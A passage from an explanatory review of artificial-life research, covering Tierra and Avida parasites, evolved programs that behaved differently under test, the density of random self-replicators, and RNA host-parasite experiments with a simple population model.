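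Ray came to agree with the critics, writing in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of rich adaptation. He thought the community as a whole had arguably grown more complex before that point, but that individual replicators generally had not.

His remedy was a version of Tierra that ran across a network of computers, where conditions varied from machine to machine and programs could move between them. The first program there had ten processors, two for copying and eight for gathering data about other machines. Evolution split the data-gathering into two jobs, raising the number of specialized processor types from two to three. Ray presented this small change as a first sign of growing complexity, but Standish, citing the team's earlier work, judged that the project had not achieved the intended growth.

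One explanation for the stasis is that the medium was too simple. Taylor argued in *Creativity in Evolution* (2001) that the theory behind systems like Tierra often neglected the design of the environment and the interactions between individuals. Thearling and Ray's experiments with two-processor programs lend this some support. With little more than the original instructions, no program evolved to use more processors. After Thearling and Ray added instructions that made it easier to divide the work, four-processor programs evolved and took over.

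The struggle between parasites and hosts could also die down. In one of those runs, parasites flourished until about 150 million clock cycles, by which time most hosts were resistant. The first parasites appear long before the stasis, so the limits on novelty restrict how far exploitation develops but don't prevent it from starting.

### Why Ray used a virtual machine

Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a real one. Ray considered it unwise to let programs evolve in the machine code of real computers. His most urgent reason was that they might turn into viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. A Tierran program is only data on the real computer, so it is no more dangerous than a text file.

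Ray repeated the argument in 1995, when he proposed the network version of Tierra. In a section titled *Containment*, he explained that Tierran programs are no more likely to work on a real computer than a Macintosh program is to run on an IBM PC. The network version would also confine them to its own virtual network.

Ray also used a virtual machine because it could be moved to new hardware when the old hardware became obsolete. He noted that if real machine code is too brittle to evolve, there may be no danger of escape.

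This containment protects the outside world but does not stop replicators inside the virtual machine. It also works only if no real processor can run the language. Yet Ray suggested building the best Tierran instruction sets into silicon if evolution proved useful for improving software, because a real chip would run them about a hundred times faster. He also wanted translators to turn evolved code back into ordinary machine code.

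## Avida: private memory, and parasites added on purpose

Avida kept Tierra's self-copying programs, mutation and competition but gave each program memory that no other program could use. Tierra's kind of parasite therefore could not arise in Avida, and researchers who wanted to study parasites there had to add them.

Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida* that Chris Adami began using Tierra in 1992 to see whether programs could evolve to do arithmetic. Adami monitored the numbers each program read and wrote. A program that output the sum of two inputs received extra processor time, which it could use to copy itself. Programs evolved to do some simple tasks, but Tierra was limiting as an experimental tool. In the summer of 1993, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to build a new system.

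### How programs live and copy themselves

Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, placed their programs on a grid, one to a cell, with opposite edges joined so that the grid has no border. Each program runs on its own simulated processor. Ofria and Wilke describe a later version with 26 standard instructions, in which a program copies itself in four steps:

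1. An allocation instruction lengthens the program's own memory, which until then is exactly as long as its code.
2. The program moves two pointers, the read head and the write head, to the beginning of its code and the beginning of the new space.
3. A copy instruction, repeated in a loop, copies the instruction at the read head to the write head and moves both heads forward. Occasionally it writes a random instruction instead, which is the main source of mutations.
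4. A divide instruction cuts off the new code. Avida gives this code a processor and places it in a cell, killing any program already there.

Division fails if the parent or the offspring has fewer than ten instructions, so a tiny copier like Core War's Imp could not reproduce. Experiments usually start from a hand-written program, but researchers have also searched random Avida code for replicators.

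The ancestor in the 1994 experiments had 59 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs received an average of 30 units of processor time per round. Writing the sum of two inputs earned 100 extra units, and steps toward that goal, such as reading a number or repeating it unchanged, earned less. At suitable mutation rates, every run with a population of 1,600 programs evolved addition within 50,000 rounds.

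In the later version, a program's rewards take effect only when it divides, and both parent and offspring then run faster. Ofria and Wilke explain that with immediate rewards, a mutant that performed tasks but never divided could take so much processor time that replication stopped throughout the population. Private memory would not have prevented this, because programs still share processor time.

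### Why Tierra's parasites could not arise

Tierra's 45-instruction parasite reached a copy procedure by searching neighboring programs. In Avida, the same kind of search covers only the program's own memory, so a parasite like this one finds no copy procedure. The processor runs the rest of its code without making a copy.

Tierra's cheaters would also fail in Avida. They relied on execution running past the end of one program into the next, but an Avida program's memory is circular, so execution returns to the beginning instead.

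Ofria and Wilke confirm that most Avida experiments do not let programs read or write one another's code, "so that Tierra-style parasites cannot form", although a setting lets them do so. Adami and Brown's 1994 paper doesn't mention parasites. They justified the grid on the grounds that it made the system easier to spread over many processors and kept the population diverse.

Adami and Brown measured how long genotypes (sets of identical programs) lasted in Tierra and Avida. The number of genotypes of age τ fell roughly as τ⁻ᴰ, with D about 1.6 in Tierra and 1.14 in Avida, so doubling the age cut the number by a factor of about 3 in Tierra and 2.2 in Avida. They attributed the difference to Avida's grid, where a successful program displaces only its neighbors, whereas Tierra's reaper removes programs anywhere in the soup. The absence of parasites in Avida might also have affected these figures.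 The comparison cannot separate the two effects, and the systems differ in too many ways for it to count as a controlled experiment. A better test of what private memory does to evolution would change only that setting in otherwise identical Avida runs.

### Parasites with their own code

Researchers had added parasitism to a simulation before Avida. The review *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021) describes a 1992 version of an older simulation, EVOLVE, in which O'Callaghan and Conrad let organisms gather resources from one another. Most of the resulting relationships were parasitic.

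In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) gave parasites an instruction called inject in place of divide. When a parasite has copied itself, inject tries to put the copy into the program in a randomly chosen cell. If this succeeds, the copy runs inside the host as a second thread (a separate sequence of execution on the same processor) and uses the host's processor time to copy its own code and infect others.

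Unlike a Tierra parasite, which has its own processor and uses its host's copying code, an Avida parasite has its own copying code and uses its host's processor. It therefore harms its host directly, and the experimenter decides how much. At a setting of 1, parasites take all the host's processor time and kill the host, and the two populations rise and fall in Lotka–Volterra cycles. At 0.5, the populations settle into a stable balance. Zaman and colleagues used 0.8 for most of their runs.

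Whether a parasite can infect a host depends on the logic tasks they both perform. A program performs a task when it reads binary numbers, applies a logical function such as NOT or AND to them, and outputs the result. Avida recognizes nine of these functions. A host must perform at least one to obtain the resource it needs to reproduce, but a parasite that performs any of the same functions can infect it, even if their code differs. Zaman and colleagues compared this to viruses that attack bacteria through the surface receptors the bacteria use to take in food. A host can escape by switching to another function, and parasites can evolve that function too and infect it again.

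The researchers blocked some other defenses. Hosts could not create extra threads to keep parasites out, and each host could carry only one parasite. When a host divided, Avida cleared its infection, so parasites could spread only by infecting new hosts.

Zaman and colleagues did 100 runs, each lasting 200,000 updates. An update is the time programs take to execute an average of 30 instructions each. Every run began with a 320-instruction host, and in 50 of them the researchers later exposed 400 of the 14,400 cells to an 80-instruction parasite. Both programs could perform only the logic operation NOT, and most of their code was padding.

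Parasites persisted in 41 of the 50 runs. In those runs, host diversity on the Shannon index ended up 1.78 higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.51 to 2.06) than when hosts evolved alone. The index is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of hosts that perform a particular combination of functions. With n equally common combinations, H is ln n, so a rise of 1.78 is equivalent to having about six times as many combinations. The increase was smaller, 1.15, when the researchers switched off mutation halfway through. A common type of host attracts more parasites, which gives rare types an advantage even if no new types are arising.

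These experiments show what parasites do to a population once they are in it, but provide no evidence that parasites arise spontaneously. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (2023), which used the same kind of parasite, free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, nor can parasites evolve into free-living programs.

### Parasites and complexity

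The nine functions provide a measure of complexity. The only one built into the instruction set is NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs have a 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Programs must build the others from it. NOT takes one NAND operation. EQU, which outputs 1 wherever the two inputs agree, takes five, and the shortest program that computes it needs nearly 20 instructions. In an earlier experiment, summarized by Ofria and Wilke, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs when Avida also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when it rewarded EQU alone.

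In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) asked whether parasites could drive hosts to evolve these increasingly complex functions without any extra reward for harder ones. They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without for 500,000 updates, or about 8,000 generations at the ancestral host's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the runs with parasites and in none of the runs without them. Parasites died out in 12 runs, nearly always after hosts had evolved EQU or the next most complex function.

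An arms race does not fully explain why hosts evolved more complex functions. A more complex function gives no general protection, because a parasite needs only to perform the same function to infect the host. Hosts could also have alternated between two simple functions forever. The first new function that hosts evolved was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites kept the ability to attack earlier hosts. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Returning to an abandoned function was therefore no escape, and the functions that parasites had not yet acquired were mostly the harder ones. To test this explanation, the researchers changed how the parasites evolved:

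| Treatment | Parasites | Host complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | None | Low |
| Coevolution | Evolve alongside the hosts | Highest |
| Cured | Removed halfway through | Intermediate |
| Frozen | Fixed mixture, saved halfway through an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Replayed | Changing mixture, recorded in an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Challenge | One resistant host and one parasite able to infect it, selected in turn | Same as evolution alone |

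The challenge treatment supports the explanation best. It let hosts and parasites adapt to each other but kept only one mutant at each step, so no varied parasite population could preserve old abilities. The replayed treatment is harder to interpret because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the runs, and their absence may explain some of the shortfall in complexity. The frozen treatment also produced less complexity than full coevolution, though parasites went extinct in only 3 of its 49 runs.

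Runs that started with hosts already able to perform EQU gave much the same result. Complexity fell at first as hosts escaped parasites by switching to simpler functions, but it then leveled off well above that of hosts evolving without parasites.

Parasites also changed the effects of mutations in their hosts. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each run and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but still clear between hosts that performed identical functions. A lineage that switches functions in one mutation avoids an intermediate stage in which hosts perform both functions and parasites can attack through either. Selection favored lineages that could switch this way, so the hosts became more evolvable, meaning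 better able to produce useful variants.

A single lineage was also less likely to take over when parasites were present. In runs without parasites, the most recent common ancestor of all the final hosts typically lived about 70 percent of the way through, and its descendants then displaced every other line. That ancestor typically lived 3 percent of the way through runs with parasites, and many separate lines descended from it survived to the end.

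This looks better than Tierra, where Standish found no growth in complexity despite the parasites. But hosts gained by performing harder functions only because the researchers had set up Avida to accept those functions as ways to obtain the resource. On this measure, complexity also could not rise above five, the score for EQU.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

Programs in Avida could also evolve ways around an experimenter's rules without parasites. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a case from Ofria's work on high mutation rates. Programs can adapt to these conditions by becoming less vulnerable to mutations, but they can also do better by performing tasks and copying themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study the effect of robustness alone, so he tried to keep replication from speeding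 up.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant by itself in a test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise it stayed in the population.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers and to replicate quickly otherwise. The system deleted only mutants that were faster than their parents, so it kept mutants that appeared unable to replicate. This was a natural rule, since Adami and Brown had found that over 90 percent of mutations produced programs that could not survive.

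The programs did not need to understand the test for this to happen, because the system kept deleting those that ran fast on the test inputs. The fast programs that remained were the ones that ran fast only on other inputs.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that programs encountered in the population. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Some programs evolved to use the randomness of the inputs to perform the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and its descendants were not tested again until the next mutation.

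Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself, rather than relying on the isolated test. As programs ran, he removed any that would have replicated faster than their ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues do not report how many runs showed this behavior or how long it took to evolve, so the case establishes that it can happen but not how often. Even with matched inputs, testing programs one at a time would miss interactions between them, which Ofria and Wilke acknowledged that Avida's test environment does not reproduce. For example, a Tierra parasite tested without a host would look unable to replicate.

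## How often random code copies itself: experiments from 1990 to 2017

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) recall in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* that Avida's designers wrote its ancestor by hand because they assumed replicators were too rare to find by chance. Other researchers filled a medium with random material and waited to see whether replicators would appear. They usually did, and how readily they appeared depended largely on how much of the copying was built into the medium.

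### A soup of functions

Walter Fontana introduced his function soup in *Algorithmic Chemistry* (1992) and developed it with Leo Buss. Its programs are expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and functions take other functions as input. The soup has no processors and no copy instruction. The expression λx.x returns any input unchanged. The expression λx.λy.x takes an input x and returns a function that returns x for any input.

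A typical simulation starts with 1,000 random expressions. It repeatedly picks two at random, applies one to the other, and simplifies the result. It then adds the result to the soup, keeps both originals, and removes a randomly chosen expression so the total stays constant. Some expressions can never be fully simplified, so the simulation limits the number of steps and discards any result that is still unfinished.

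In this medium, the identity function, λx.x, can copy itself, because applying it to another identity function yields a third. It is so short that random starting material is likely to contain it or soon produce it. Fontana and Buss found that soups typically ended up full of such copiers, an outcome they called Level 0. When they barred every collision that copied one of the participants, the soups settled into sets of functions that produced one another, though none copied itself. They called this Level 1.

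Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, got the original code running again and found that takeover by the identity function was less certain than Fontana and Buss had thought. They ran 1,000 soups with copying allowed, for six million collisions each, and added 100 new random expressions after every million collisions except the last. Many soups ended with only a few kinds of expression, but others kept tens or hundreds, and one held steady at about 380 despite the additions.

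Mathis and colleagues also took 50 of the final mixed soups and replaced part of each with identity functions. Even with 90 percent replaced, most soups still contained other functions after another million collisions. One reason is that the identity function returns whatever it acts on, so it copies other functions as well as itself.

Copying arises easily in the function soup because the medium makes it trivial. However, the identity function, like Core War's Imp, has almost nothing in it to vary. The Level 1 sets have much more internal structure but do not combine easily. When Mathis and colleagues put two of them into one soup, both survived in a recognizable form in only about 5 percent of 455 trials, and neither did in about 68 percent.

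### Amoeba

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories worked with something closer to ordinary code. *The spontaneous generation of digital "Life"* (1996) describes the first version of his Tierra-like system Amoeba, which had 16 instructions. According to a *New Scientist* report quoted in *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996), Pargellis filled 700 of its 1,000 memory slots with random strings of 1 to 25 instructions, and the computer then ran them. Most did nothing of note, but some happened to move or copy pieces of code between slots, and in 3 percent of these cases this produced a string that could copy itself.

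That percentage counts only cases in which running code had already rearranged other code, so it is not a replicator density (the fraction of all possible programs of a given length that can copy themselves). But *Self-Replicating Structures* (Reggia, Lohn and Chou, 1998) reports that Pargellis found longer random strings were more likely to be replicators. The replicators shrank after they appeared.

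A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a string would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that replicators arose with only seven. They formed colonies of about 200 and shared instruction pointers with their neighbors, so no member needed the code to keep its own pointer. If each essential instruction must be one particular choice out of 32, a replicator that needs seven is 32² = 1,024 times as likely to arise by chance as one that needs nine.

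Estimates based on running programs one at a time may miss some replicators, because a string that fails to copy itself alone may succeed among others like it, much as Tierra's social programs did. Viruses also appeared in Amoeba, so both its replicators and the programs that exploited them came from random code.

*Digital Life Behavior in the Amoeba World* notes that the 32 instructions were also computationally universal, meaning they could in principle express any computation. Spontaneous replicators are therefore not limited to languages too weak to do anything else.

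### Loops in a stirred grid

Hui-Hsien Chou and James Reggia looked for spontaneous replicators in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at once by a rule that depends only on each cell and its neighbors. Their replicators are much smaller than the self-reproducing machine von Neumann designed for such a grid. Each is a loop of cells around which signals circulate. Copies of the signals travel out along an arm, where the signal > makes the arm longer and the signal L makes it turn left. After enough turns, the arm closes on itself and separates as a new loop.

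The grid starts with randomly placed components that belong to no loop. Rules adapted from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, keep them changing. An empty cell with exactly three active neighbors becomes active, and an active cell stays active only if it has two or three. *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space* (Chou, 1996) adds rules that detect four cells arranged as two Os above an L and a >. When this "Adam Loop" appears, its cells switch to the rules for loops and it begins to replicate.

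In one of Chou's examples, the arrangement appeared after eight steps, and there were four loops by step 51. Loops appeared in 80 of 81 runs, on grids from 50 by 50 to 200 by 200 cells. The exception was a small, sparse grid in which all activity died out after 95 steps.

A rough calculation shows why success was so common. If a quarter of the cells are active and the six active states (O, L and four directions of >) are equally common, a given block of four cells matches the pattern, in one of its four rotations, with probability 4 × (1/24)⁴, or about 1 in 83,000. A 200-by-200 grid contains 40,000 such blocks, and the Game of Life rules keep changing their contents.

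Chou and Reggia had therefore built a world in which a replicator was nearly certain to appear. Nobody placed the first loop, but the rules specified what it looked like and how it copied itself, so 80 out of 81 doesn't show how often copying arises in media designed for other purposes. This objection applies less to *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (2023), because its cells have only two states, too few to include special markers to identify which cells belong to a loop. Under the rule it presents, clusters that duplicate themselves form from sparse random starts.

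Unlike Amoeba's replicators, the loops started small and grew. When a loop died, it left a marker, and another loop that picked it up gained an extra > signal and built larger offspring. Reggia and colleagues attributed the contrast with Amoeba partly to their hand-crafted rules and partly to starting from single components rather than whole strings of instructions.

### Measuring how rare replicators are

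Christoph Adami, one of Avida's developers, proposed a common scale for the rarity of replicators in *Information-Theoretic Considerations Concerning the Origin of Life* (2014), building on an idea of the biologist Jack Szostak. Suppose that a medium has D instructions. There are then N = Dᴸ programs of length L. If Nₑ of them can copy themselves, the information content of a replicator is

I = −log_D(Nₑ/N).

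The unit is the mer, which is the information in one instruction when only one of the D choices will do. If a single program of length L can replicate, I equals L. If every program can, I is zero. Turned around, the formula gives the chance that one random program is a replicator:

P = Nₑ/N = D⁻ᴵ.

Each additional mer makes replicators D times rarer, where D is the number of available instructions. In Avida, D is 26, so one mer equals about 4.7 bits.

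The formula can't predict the density of replicators in a new medium, because finding I requires counting them first. But it shows that a replicator's length is a poor guide to its rarity. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, illustrate this with an imaginary world in which a string of letters can replicate if it contains the word "origins" anywhere. Among seven-letter strings, one in about 8 billion qualifies. A string of 1,000 letters has 994 places where the word could start, so about one in 8 million qualifies, even though the chance of producing any particular 1,000-letter string is 26⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

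### Fifty-eight in a billion

Avida's standard hand-written replicator of 15 instructions is one of 26¹⁵ possible programs of that length. If it were the only one that could copy itself, a random program of that length would have about a 6 × 10⁻²² chance of being a replicator. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs per second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators. That search would take one second at the speed assumed in the 50,000-year estimate. The density of replicators, 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, is about 14 orders of magnitude higher than the naive estimate.

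The naive estimate correctly gave the chance of finding one particular program, but not the chance of finding any program that copies itself. A density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ implies that nearly 100 trillion programs of 15 instructions can copy themselves. Their information content is about 5.1 mers, or 5.1 instructions' worth, which leaves roughly ten instructions' worth free to vary.

To count as a replicator, a program had to divide before executing 20 times as many instructions as its code contained, and its offspring also had to be able to reproduce. Many random programs divided into two pieces that could not reproduce.

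Adami and LaBar also sampled programs of other lengths. Two later studies tested every possible program of seven, eight and nine instructions: *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) and *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (C G and Adami, 2021).

| Length | Programs tested | Replicators | Per billion | Information (mers) |
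|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All 11.9 million | 0 | 0 | – |
| 6 | All 309 million | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 | All 8 billion | 0 | 0 | – |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 4.4 | 5.91 |
| 9 | All 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 6.7 | 5.77 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 58 | 5.11 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 106 | 4.93 |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 57 | 5.10 |

In theory, the chance of finding a replicator should depend only on information content, which the table shows changes somewhat with program length. Replicators become more common up to 30 instructions because the essential code can sit in more places. They seem to become rarer again at 100 instructions. Adami and LaBar suggest that some instructions prevent replication wherever they occur, and a longer program is more likely to contain one.

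LaBar and colleagues mention that Avida does not allow programs shorter than eight instructions (the limit was ten in the version described earlier). If so, the searches at five, six and seven could not have found anything, and the empty rows are not evidence for C G and colleagues' conclusion that copying takes at least eight instructions.

### Replicators come in clusters

The 914 replicators of eight instructions are clustered among the 209 billion possible programs. Each program has 200 variants that differ from it in one instruction. If replicators were scattered at random, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of having another replicator among its variants. In fact, 894 of the 914 have at least one variant that also replicates.

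C G and colleagues sorted the replicators into 41 clusters. Changing one instruction at a time can turn any replicator into any other in its cluster, and every program along the way can also replicate. Twenty clusters have a single member, while the 13 largest contain almost 96 percent of the replicators.

All 914 replicators contain the instructions that allocate memory, copy and divide, but they fall into two types. About three-quarters are fg types, named after the letters for a pair of instructions they tend to share. The fg types include an instruction that jumps to a marked position in the program. The rest are hc types, which include one that jumps by a distance held in a register. No single change turns one type into the other.

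Programs of nine instructions show the same pattern on a larger scale. C G and Adami found 84 clusters, the largest with 27,753 members. The most robust replicator still works after 74 of its 225 possible single mutations, while the least robust fails after any of them.

Clustering affects whether a replicator can evolve after it arises. A replicator with no working neighbors can multiply but not evolve, because every mutation stops it from copying itself.

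### Biased sampling

Adami and LaBar made replicators more common in Avida by biasing random programs toward the instructions that replicators contain most often. They counted how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators of length 15 and then generated another billion programs with those frequencies. This time they found 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many.

The gain was larger than they had predicted. If H is the entropy of the instruction frequencies in mers, equal to 1 when all instructions are equally common, their approximation gives a gain of Dᴸ⁽¹⁻ᴴ⁾. For the 58 replicators, H was 0.91, so the predicted gain was 26^(15 × 0.09), or about 81. This was probably too low partly because the approximation ignores how certain instructions work best in certain combinations.

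A bias in the instruction frequencies does not always make replicators more common. A mixture without the divide instruction also has lower entropy, but it can never produce a replicator. Even frequencies taken from real replicators worked less well for programs of a different length. For programs of eight instructions, frequencies from eight-instruction replicators yielded 230 replicators per 100 million programs, while frequencies from 15-instruction replicators yielded about 16.

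These counts make an earlier result look less impressive. Adami had cited a search by Matt Rupp and colleagues, who used a biased mixture of instructions to generate 200 million programs of 100 instructions and found 10 replicators, or 50 per billion. He considered this a tremendous gain because he estimated the chance without bias at about 26⁻¹⁵. The later search without bias found 57 per billion at the same length. Avida's instruction set changed over the years, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that Rupp's bias helped.

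Adami and LaBar needed a supply of replicators to work out the right bias, so their method seems limited to people who already have replicators. Experiments with Amoeba suggest that a soup may be able to bias itself. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017), Greenbaum and Pargellis changed the system in ways they expected to make a chance replicator highly unlikely. Replicators arose anyway, in stages. Some instructions became more common than others, then short blocks of code spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks combined into programs that could copy themselves.

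If this happens generally, replicators will appear in a soup sooner than predicted by multiplying their density by the number of random programs tried. That calculation treats each program as a fresh random draw, but code running in a soup changes the material from which later programs form. Amoeba has no write protection, so any program can alter its neighbors. The Avida searches ruled this out by testing every program alone.

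### Which random replicators can evolve

LaBar and colleagues studied the 170 replicators found in random samples of programs with 8, 15 and 30 instructions. Even with mutation switched off, the replicators of length 15 and 30 produced offspring that differed from them, usually by being shorter. Some of these offspring then copied themselves more faithfully. LaBar and colleagues called the parent programs proto-replicators. Evolution can start from these programs too, so counting only exact copiers underestimates the number of possible starting points.

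After 1,000 generations, all but about 3 percent of the 170 replicators had more than doubled their fitness. All 58 replicators of length 15 also evolved the ability to perform at least one of Avida's logic tasks in some of their runs. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one run out of ten, a lower rate than any of the 58. So replicators found by chance are not necessarily worse starting points for evolution than hand-written ones, at least in a medium designed for evolving programs.

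Results were less uniform across the complete set of 914 replicators. C G and colleagues started ten populations from each replicator and let them evolve for 20,000 updates. Nearly all became fitter, but only the fg types evolved new logic tasks. The fg types also grew longer than the hc types, which gave them more code for building new abilities. If the first replicator in a medium happened to be an hc type, its descendants might therefore do little besides copy themselves, at least for a long time.

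That would matter less if replicators arose often. C G and colleagues also put ten copies of all 914 replicators into one population and ran it 200 times. In 131 runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of three fg types, which were the fastest replicators at the start. The outcome depended mostly on which replicators copied themselves fastest, whereas with only one replicator it would depend on which one had arisen by chance.

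### What Avida supplies

These densities don't apply directly to other computers, because Avida makes copying easy. To copy itself, a random program needs only Avida's allocate, copy and divide instructions and some way of repeating the copy step. Adami and LaBar observe that if one instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find.

Avida also gives each random program a processor and starts it at its first instruction, with no other program to overwrite it. The counts therefore measure how often a random program can replicate under good conditions, which is relevant to the rate of appearance λ but not to the establishment probability q.

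Replicators may not be negligibly rare even where copying takes more work. The smallest replicator Ray saw in Tierra had 22 instructions, and the chance of producing that exact program at random is 32⁻²², or about 8 × 10⁻³⁴. Like the figure of 6 × 10⁻²² for Avida, this is only a lower bound on the density of replicators of that length, because an unknown number of other programs may also work.

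## Why parasites keep appearing: RNA experiments and models, 1967 to 2026

Parasites appeared in Barricelli's number worlds, Tierra and Amoeba, although the three systems work in very different ways. They also appear among molecules of RNA, which is chemically similar to DNA and stores the genes of some viruses. RNA is a chain of nucleotides, small units that come in four kinds, and an enzyme can copy the chain one nucleotide at a time. Nobody designed the rules of this chemistry, so RNA is a good check on whether the parasites in computer worlds are just a product of how people built those worlds.

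### RNA that shrank in a test tube

The RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, encodes the main part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies that RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They put it in a test tube with purified enzyme and nucleotides, and after 20 minutes moved a small sample into a fresh tube of enzyme and nucleotides. They made 74 transfers, shortening the interval in stages to 5 minutes, which favored the molecules that took the least time to copy.

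After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, each RNA molecule was only 17 percent as long as the original. The enzyme now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight and, because the molecules were shorter, about 15 times as fast by number (2.6 ÷ 0.17). The shorter length alone accounts for a factor of about 6. Mills and colleagues suggested that the RNA had also become better at engaging the enzyme.

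Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete a round of copying, so the surviving 17 percent must have included whatever the enzyme needs to recognize and copy a molecule. The RNA no longer needed the virus's other genes, including the code for the enzyme itself, because the experimenters supplied fresh enzyme in every tube. The shrunken RNA therefore resembled a parasite in relying on an enzyme it did not encode, but it had no host to harm.

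### Hosts that make their own enzyme

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan built a system with a host RNA, about 2,000 nucleotides long, that encodes the main part of Qβ replicase. A solution of components from the bacterium *E. coli* translates the code into protein, and the resulting enzyme copies the RNA. Occasionally a copy lacks most or all of the enzyme code. The most common parasites that arise this way are about 220 nucleotides long, and they multiply only when a host's enzyme copies them.

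In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) ran this system both as a well-mixed liquid and as water droplets about 2 micrometers across, suspended in oil. Both versions began with host RNA and no parasites. Every five hours the researchers diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh solution, and they stirred the droplets hard enough to mix their contents.

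Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours in both forms and soon outnumbered the hosts by about 100 to 1. In the undivided liquid, hosts and parasites then declined until the researchers could detect neither, and neither reappeared over several more rounds. In the droplets, both populations recovered after about 45 hours, rose until about 70 hours, and fell again.

### Why a well-mixed system collapses

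A small model reproduces the collapse. Let R be the amount of host, P the amount of parasite and S the free space, scaled so that R + P + S = 1. Hosts make the enzyme, so the amount of enzyme is proportional to R. Copying requires an enzyme to meet an RNA molecule and leaves less free space:

R′ = k·R·R·S − d·R

P′ = a·R·P·S − d·P

R′ and P′ are rates of change, k and a are the copying rates of hosts and parasites, and d is the rate at which both decay. Dividing the first equation by R and the second by P gives the growth rate per molecule, which is kRS − d for hosts and aRS − d for parasites. The ratio x = P/R grows at the difference between them:

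x′/x = P′/P − R′/R = (a − k)·R·S

Decay cancels out, and the shortage of space slows hosts and parasites equally. If a is greater than k, the ratio of parasites to hosts keeps rising as long as there are any hosts, parasites and free space. The populations therefore cannot settle at a constant level, and they cannot cycle, because a cycle would bring the ratio back down. If the hosts survived indefinitely, the ratio would grow without limit, which is impossible because P cannot exceed 1. So the hosts die out, and the parasites follow because nothing makes the enzyme.

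Suppose that k = 1 and d = 0.1. Hosts on their own settle at about 89 percent of the space, where copying balances decay. A few parasites with a = 2 arrive and at first double about every 7 units of time. Once they occupy more than about 37 percent of the space, the hosts can't replace their losses at any density. Hosts that fall below about 11 percent will die out even if every parasite vanishes, because RNA and enzyme will meet too rarely. Bansho and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the hosts in their undivided liquid never recovered. The hosts had become so sparse that their enzyme was too dilute to encounter RNA.

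Tierra's hosts could recover from low numbers because each carried its own copying loop. If a host can copy itself without meeting another host's enzyme, the equation for hosts becomes R′ = k·R·S − d·R, and the ratio of parasites to hosts changes at the rate (aR − k)·S. This rate is negative when hosts are scarce, so the ratio falls and the two populations can rise and fall in turn.

The collapse depends on a being greater than k. A new parasite need not have this advantage at first. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, a review, points out that most mutations that disable an RNA's catalytic function still leave an RNA that can be copied. At first, such a mutant replicates about as fast as its host. But it has no function to preserve, so it can lose length freely, and each loss makes it faster to copy. In Bansho and colleagues' measurements,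 the enzyme completed about 14 copies of the parasite in the time it took to complete one copy of the host, which was nine times the parasite's length. The parasite bound to the enzyme less readily, which reduced its overall advantage, a/k in the model, to about 5.

### The argument that parasites are inevitable

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argued that parasites will always evolve. In their account, a host needs both the code for a copying enzyme and a signal that the enzyme must recognize before it starts copying. If the code and the signal are at least partly separate, a deletion can remove some of the code and leave the signal intact. This produces a parasite that is shorter than its host but still gets copied. Known recognition signals are much shorter than genes, so a parasite can lose much of the host's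 sequence.

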